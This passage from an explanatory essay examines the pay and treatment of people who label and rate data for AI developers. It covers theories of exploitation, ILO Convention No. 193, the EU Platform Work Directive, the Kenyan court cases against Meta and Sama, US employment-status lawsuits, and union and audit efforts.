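Low pay is the most disputed of the four. The value a worker produces is hard to define, because developers could not have built today's chatbots without human judgements, but one more label among many thousands changes a model very little. Some economists say an employer exploits workers by paying them less than one additional worker adds to its output, and by that standard a low rate for a single label might be fair. Snyder would still object if a full-time worker could not live on it. In *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, Ferguson challenges the common view that sweatshops are wrong because their pay is unfair.

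If a platform states clearly that training is unpaid, workers can calculate their effective hourly pay, and the dispute is again about low pay. But if it advertises $15 an hour without mentioning the unpaid hours, it misleads workers about how much they will earn for their time. Refusing to pay for work it has already accepted is worse, because it breaks the agreement on which the defence of low-paid work depends. None of the accounts justifies this unless the worker obtained the money by fraud.

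Hiding disturbing content from workers is also wrong on every account, although Vrousalis might call it deception and reserve "exploitation" for the use of power. Zwolinski's defence does not cover it either, because he says that a choice reveals which option a person prefers "as he understands them". Taking a job therefore doesn't show that a worker accepts risks the company has concealed. It is less clear how often companies do this. The bonus on Sama's OpenAI project suggests that labellers knew the material was explicit, but a general warning may not prepare someone for a detailed description of child abuse.

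A developer cannot avoid blame simply by leaving labellers' working conditions to its supplier. On Ferguson's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an exploiter must gain unfairly and must believe, or be in a position where it ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other person. A company that never asks what its labellers have to read, or whether they can refuse, could meet the second condition through negligence.

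Dismissal without appeal is clearly wrong on the domination account if the company profits from workers' fear of being dismissed. Wertheimer's account is more permissive, because well-informed people might accept insecure work in return for higher pay. But the usual defence, that better conditions would reduce the number of jobs, is weak here. The cheat-detection software in the earlier example flagged 278 of a platform's 10,000 workers in the first month. If a reviewer earned $20 an hour and spent 20 minutes on each case, checking all 278 would cost about $1,850, or less than 19 cents for each worker on the platform.

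## Law, court cases and worker organisation

A data worker who wants to challenge low pay or a dismissal first has to work out which company is legally responsible. The AI developer often sets the price and pace of the work, but another company signs the worker's contract. The developer can argue that it is not the employer, while a task platform can argue that the worker is self-employed and so has no right to a minimum wage. If the companies are based abroad, a court may also have to decide whether it can hear the case.

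### The international convention on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding international standard for platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists Australia, Indonesia and Mexico among the countries in favour, the United States and New Zealand among those against, and the United Kingdom among those that abstained. American opposition matters for raters because Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are American companies.

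The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a digital labour platform as a company or person that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a client's request. The work can be online or in person, and the worker can be employed or self-employed. Human Rights Watch counts data labelling and content moderation among the online work covered. A government that meets "special problems of a substantial nature" may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers, but must consult employers and unions first and give its reasons to the ILO.

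The rules on pay are weaker for self-employed people. Governments must ensure that all platform workers receive what they are owed in full and on time, with clear information about deductions. But only employees must receive at least the minimum wage, and governments need only "give consideration" to a similar rule for everyone else. The convention has no specific rule on paying for waiting, tests or training. If a platform's terms allow it to pay nothing for rejected answers and a reviewer rejects a good one, a self-employed rater would first have to show that the platform owed them any money.

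A rater's employment status therefore matters a great deal. The convention requires governments to take measures to ensure that this status depends mainly on how people work and are paid. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) argues that a contract calling someone self-employed should not decide their status if they cannot negotiate prices, build up clients or choose how to work. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, tends to read unclear wording in workers' favour.

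Outlier's raters could argue that they are employees because the platform sets their pay, times their tasks and sometimes takes screenshots. Outlier could answer that they choose their hours and can turn down any task. The worker in the earlier example earned an effective $4.50 an hour. If that worker were an employee in a country with a minimum wage of $10 an hour, and the law counted all the hours as work, the platform would owe another $5.50 for each hour.

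### Automated decisions and closed accounts

The convention gives self-employed workers more protection against software that manages them. Before people start work, a platform must tell them whether it uses automated systems to monitor or evaluate them or make decisions about their work. If such a system makes a significant decision that harms their access to work, they can ask for a written explanation. They can also ask for a review if it withholds money they are owed or suspends or closes their account. Governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in both the explanation and the review.

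De Stefano thinks this means that a person must be able to examine the facts and reverse the decision, since software that checks the same data by the same rules would probably repeat the original mistake. But employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated this article in private, so there is little record of what they meant. The ILO had also planned to adopt a recommendation with more detailed guidance, but ran out of time.

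Because workers have to request a review, some mistakes will go uncorrected. The cheat-detection software in the earlier example flagged 98 honest workers in its first month. If half of them asked for a review and every review reached the right result, the other 49 would still be suspended. Some workers may not know they can ask, and others may expect to find work elsewhere before they get an answer. Governments must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a platform could cite that protection as a reason to keep its explanations vague.

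Governments must prohibit account closures on discriminatory or "otherwise unlawful" grounds. De Stefano argues that "otherwise unlawful" can include arbitrary closures, because many legal systems require the parties to a contract to act in good faith. He also thinks "suspension" can cover hidden penalties, such as blocking a worker's access to tasks while leaving the account open. A court could read both terms more narrowly. A worker who stops seeing tasks would also find it hard to tell a penalty from a shortage of work.

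The convention also requires that workers be able to leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in "imminent and serious danger", without suffering undue consequences. De Stefano's examples include an online worker exposed to harmful content. This right would help someone who opens a task and finds a description of child abuse. It is less useful when distress builds up over months of milder material, since no single task may seem an imminent danger. A separate duty to prevent work-related illness may help more there, for example if a government uses it to limit hours spent on disturbing tasks.

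### Work across borders

Each country that ratifies the convention must apply it to platforms operating in its territory and to people working there. If Kenya ratified it, it would cover a rater in Nairobi even if the platform and its client were American. Kenya might still struggle to enforce a decision against a company with no office or money there. The ILO's Q&A *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* notes that delegates also adopted a resolution drawing attention to cooperation between countries.

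A worker's terms should "preferably" follow the law of the country where the work takes place, but national laws and international agreements can provide otherwise, and the contract is also taken into account. A platform's terms might therefore require workers to bring disputes in California, under Californian law. De Stefano argues that a court should not enforce such a clause if it makes a claim impractical, because the convention also promises workers "easy access" to effective remedies. For example, a worker owed $200 for rejected tasks is unlikely to hire a lawyer on another continent to recover it.

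### Whether it reaches outsourcing firms

The convention will probably exclude many employees of outsourcing firms, because a firm whose managers assign the work and pay monthly salaries does not fit the definition of a platform. These employees still have employment rights under national law, but they would not gain the convention's rights to an explanation and a review when software penalises them.

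The definition of an intermediary could extend coverage to some of them. It includes companies that supply a platform worker's labour under a contract with the platform or through a chain of subcontractors. Microsoft's UHRS fits easily, because people can reach its tasks only through companies such as Clickworker. Sama's work for Meta is a harder case. If Meta's own software assigned the tasks and tracked the workers, a lawyer could argue that Meta was the platform and Sama the intermediary. Meta could reply that it was an ordinary client buying a service.

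Where a country allows intermediaries, its government must decide which duties fall on them and which on the platform. Eurofound (2026), the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, concludes that platforms cannot use intermediaries to bypass the convention, but this depends on how well each government divides the duties. If a law made only the intermediary responsible for wages, workers could still lose wages they were owed when the intermediary closed.

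### Ratification

The convention binds only the countries that ratify it. It comes into force 12 months after the ILO registers the second ratification, so it could not take effect before June 2027, a year after the vote. For each country that ratifies later, it takes effect 12 months after the ILO registers that country's ratification. A country that has ratified cannot leave until ten years after the convention first comes into force.

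No country appears to have ratified the convention by early December 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* gives no date for its entry into force. *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention* (Ecaldre, 2026) reports that a network of outsourcing employees in the Philippines called for ratification a week after the vote. BWI's *Mauritius* reports that union leaders there met the labour minister on 7 September to ask for ratification. For data workers, ratification by the Philippines, Kenya or India would matter more than ratification by most rich countries, because the convention protects people in the country where they work.

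### The EU directive on platform work

The European Union had already adopted the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It protects people who do platform work in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it covers Outlier's raters in Portugal but not those in India. It is stricter than the convention on several points.

| | Convention No. 193 | EU directive |
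|---|---|---|
| Employment status | Governments must ensure that it follows the facts | The law presumes employment if the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise |
| Suspended or closed accounts | Workers can ask for a review with appropriate human involvement | Only a person can decide to suspend or dismiss someone |
| Monitoring | Platforms must tell workers about it in advance and protect their data | Platforms must tell workers about it and cannot process data on their emotional or psychological state |
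| Workers' representatives | Platforms must inform them about automated systems | Platforms must consult them before changing those systems |

The presumption of employment helps raters because the platform has to prove that they are independent, and it holds most of the evidence. Raters don't know how its software distributes tasks, for example. According to the European Parliament's summary, workers' representatives and national authorities can also invoke the presumption, so a rater who fears losing an account doesn't have to act alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, estimates that platforms misclassify one in five of their workers.

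Requiring a person to decide on suspensions should prevent some mistakes. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. But a person can approve whatever the software suggests. In the cheat-detection example, reviewing all 278 flagged accounts would take about 93 hours at 20 minutes each, but a little over two hours at 30 seconds each. A platform that wants to save money has a reason to prefer the quicker check.

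EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law. France was drafting one but had admitted it would be late.

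The delay affects workers, who generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. Of the four countries where noyb filed its privacy complaints about Outlier, only Italy met the deadline. The EU's Court of Justice can fine the others. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay with a directive on whistleblowers.

Some new laws may also be weak. Unions warn that governments plan to use the change to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). In Germany, subcontracting is a particular concern. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a proposal to make food-delivery platforms employ their riders directly. A similar rule for data work would stop platforms from passing their duties to intermediaries, but it would also affect legitimate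 specialist firms.

The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that platforms will have to declare work to the authorities in the country where people do it. If platforms report online work separately from deliveries and taxi rides, this could give governments their first reliable figures on how many people rate chatbots from home.

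### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Kenyan courts have already considered whether a client can be responsible for an outsourcing firm's workers, though the workers in these cases moderated Facebook posts rather than rating chatbots. Daniel Motaung, a South African whom the outsourcing firm Sama dismissed in 2019 after he tried to organise his colleagues, sued Sama and its client Meta in May 2022. His allegations include forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting.

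Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, because it was a foreign company and did not employ the moderators. In February 2023 the Employment and Labour Relations Court in Nairobi refused to remove Meta from the case.

The next month, after Sama announced that it would stop moderating, other moderators began a second case, which grew to include about 185 people. They accuse Sama of dismissing them unlawfully, and Majorel of refusing, on Meta's instructions, to hire them for the same work. In June 2023 a judge provisionally treated Meta as their main employer, citing its control over the work. Meta appealed in both cases, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed its appeals and allowed the cases to proceed.

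Those rulings established that Meta could be sued in Kenya, but not whether it had broken the law or owed anyone money. In 2026 former moderators were still seeking compensation.

Sama's liquidation makes it more important whether Meta is also liable. Suppose a court awarded the moderators $10 million, and Sama could pay its creditors only 20 cents per dollar owed. The moderators would get $2 million from Sama. If the court also held Meta fully liable, they could collect the other $8 million from it. A closed company may also be slower to produce payslips, contracts and messages from its client, which the moderators may need to prove who controlled their work.

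The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, introduced in Kenya's Senate in 2024, would make outsourcing firms, rather than their clients, liable for workers' claims. Supporters hope this would bring more jobs to Kenya. It might, since foreign clients can easily send the work elsewhere. But Sama's closure shows the danger of making only the outsourcing firm liable. If the firm runs out of money, its workers have nobody left to claim from.

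The cases matter to raters because many work under similar arrangements. A rater at an outsourcing firm may follow the developer's guidelines, use its software and work to its deadlines. If a court makes a final ruling that this kind of control makes Meta an employer, raters in Kenya could use the same argument against an AI developer. The argument would be weaker against a client that only buys finished labels from a firm that trains its own staff and sets their pace. Courts in other countries would not have to follow the Kenyan decision.

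### Lawsuits in the United States

Most lawsuits by raters in the United States are about employment status. Starting in December 2024, former workers sued Scale AI in California, alleging that it had wrongly treated them as self-employed and underpaid them. In May 2025, a worker brought a similar case against Surge AI, which runs the platform DataAnnotation, and sought to represent others. The worker alleges that the company avoided paying for training and some of the time spent on tasks.

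California's law is favourable to such claims. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that

- it does not control how the person works,
- the work is outside its usual business, and
- the person has an independent trade of the same kind.

The second condition looks especially difficult for companies that sell training data to meet, because raters make the product they sell. A platform might answer that its real business is connecting clients with freelancers. Scale settled its cases by agreeing to pay $12.5 million, without a ruling on this question, so the settlement does not bind Surge AI or Mercor.

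Many platforms' terms also require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, often one at a time. Mercor has asked a Texas court to order this. A rater owed $500 has little reason to go through arbitration alone, but ten thousand such raters together have claims worth $5 million, enough to interest a law firm. Whether workers can sue as a group may therefore matter as much as whether they are right about their status.

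GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 raters in August 2025. At least two of them complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects employees' right to act together over pay and conditions. One alleged that he was dismissed for raising the issue of pay transparency, and the other alleged that he was dismissed for speaking up for himself and his colleagues.

American law protects most employees who discuss their wages, even if they have no union. To succeed, the raters would have to show that their complaints led to their dismissal. GlobalLogic's explanation that the project was in "ramp-down" would be a defence if the company would have dismissed the same people without the complaints. One useful test is whether raters who had complained were more likely to lose their jobs than colleagues doing the same work. If the raters won, they could usually return to their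 old jobs and receive back pay, but the jobs may no longer exist.

Self-employed raters do not have this protection. Someone on Outlier who lost an account after complaining about pay would first have to prove that they were really an employee. The GlobalLogic raters had a clear employer, but to hold Google responsible they would need to show that Google controlled their conditions closely enough to be a joint employer. Google has said that its suppliers are responsible for those conditions.

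### Unions, audits and company promises

Organising has brought some raters higher pay without a court case. In January 2023, after a campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union, raters on Google projects at Appen won a raise to between $14 and $14.50 an hour. Some had been earning about $10. Google was a good target because it was well known and had published a minimum pay standard for its suppliers' workers, which the raters could say it was failing to meet. Campaigning is harder when workers do not know who the client is.

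Raters who work from home may never meet, and a platform can read messages on its own forums. The EU directive requires platforms to provide a private channel where workers can talk and organise. Workers also need protection from being penalised by software for collective action. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. A rating platform could do the same by sending fewer tasks to people who log off together.

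Kenya's Data Labelers Association represents workers at outsourcing firms and on platforms. It has helped produce evidence that individual workers could not, such as the WageIndicator survey. Bargaining over pay is more difficult, because in some countries self-employed people who agree on a minimum price can break competition law. Convention No. 193 would help, because governments that ratify it must respect all platform workers' right to bargain collectively.

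Workers in Europe can also use a privacy law, the GDPR, to request a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, which may include their working hours, scores and the reasons for a suspension. One worker's file shows little about a platform's general practices, but if 200 workers compared theirs, they could estimate how much time goes unpaid and whether reviewers reject some groups' work more often. The method depends on companies replying, and noyb alleges that Scale ignored four such requests. Large fines may encourage companies to take workers' rights more seriously. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

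Fairwork's assessments brought some improvements at Sama. Fairwork can publish a low score, but it cannot order an inspection or make a client pay more.

AI developers could require such inspections in their contracts. Anthropic states in its system cards that it works only with data platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow the worker wellbeing standards in its supplier contract. This is more than many buyers promise, and the contract lets Anthropic act against a supplier that breaks the rules. But the statement does not define fair pay or name the platforms, so raters cannot tell whether the promise applies to them.

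A developer could fix this at little cost by publishing the names of its suppliers and the lowest effective hourly pay it accepts. Raters could then compare that figure with their own earnings and report any supplier that fell short. If the developer worried that competitors would learn which suppliers it uses and what it pays, it could reduce that risk by giving the details only to an independent auditor and the workers.
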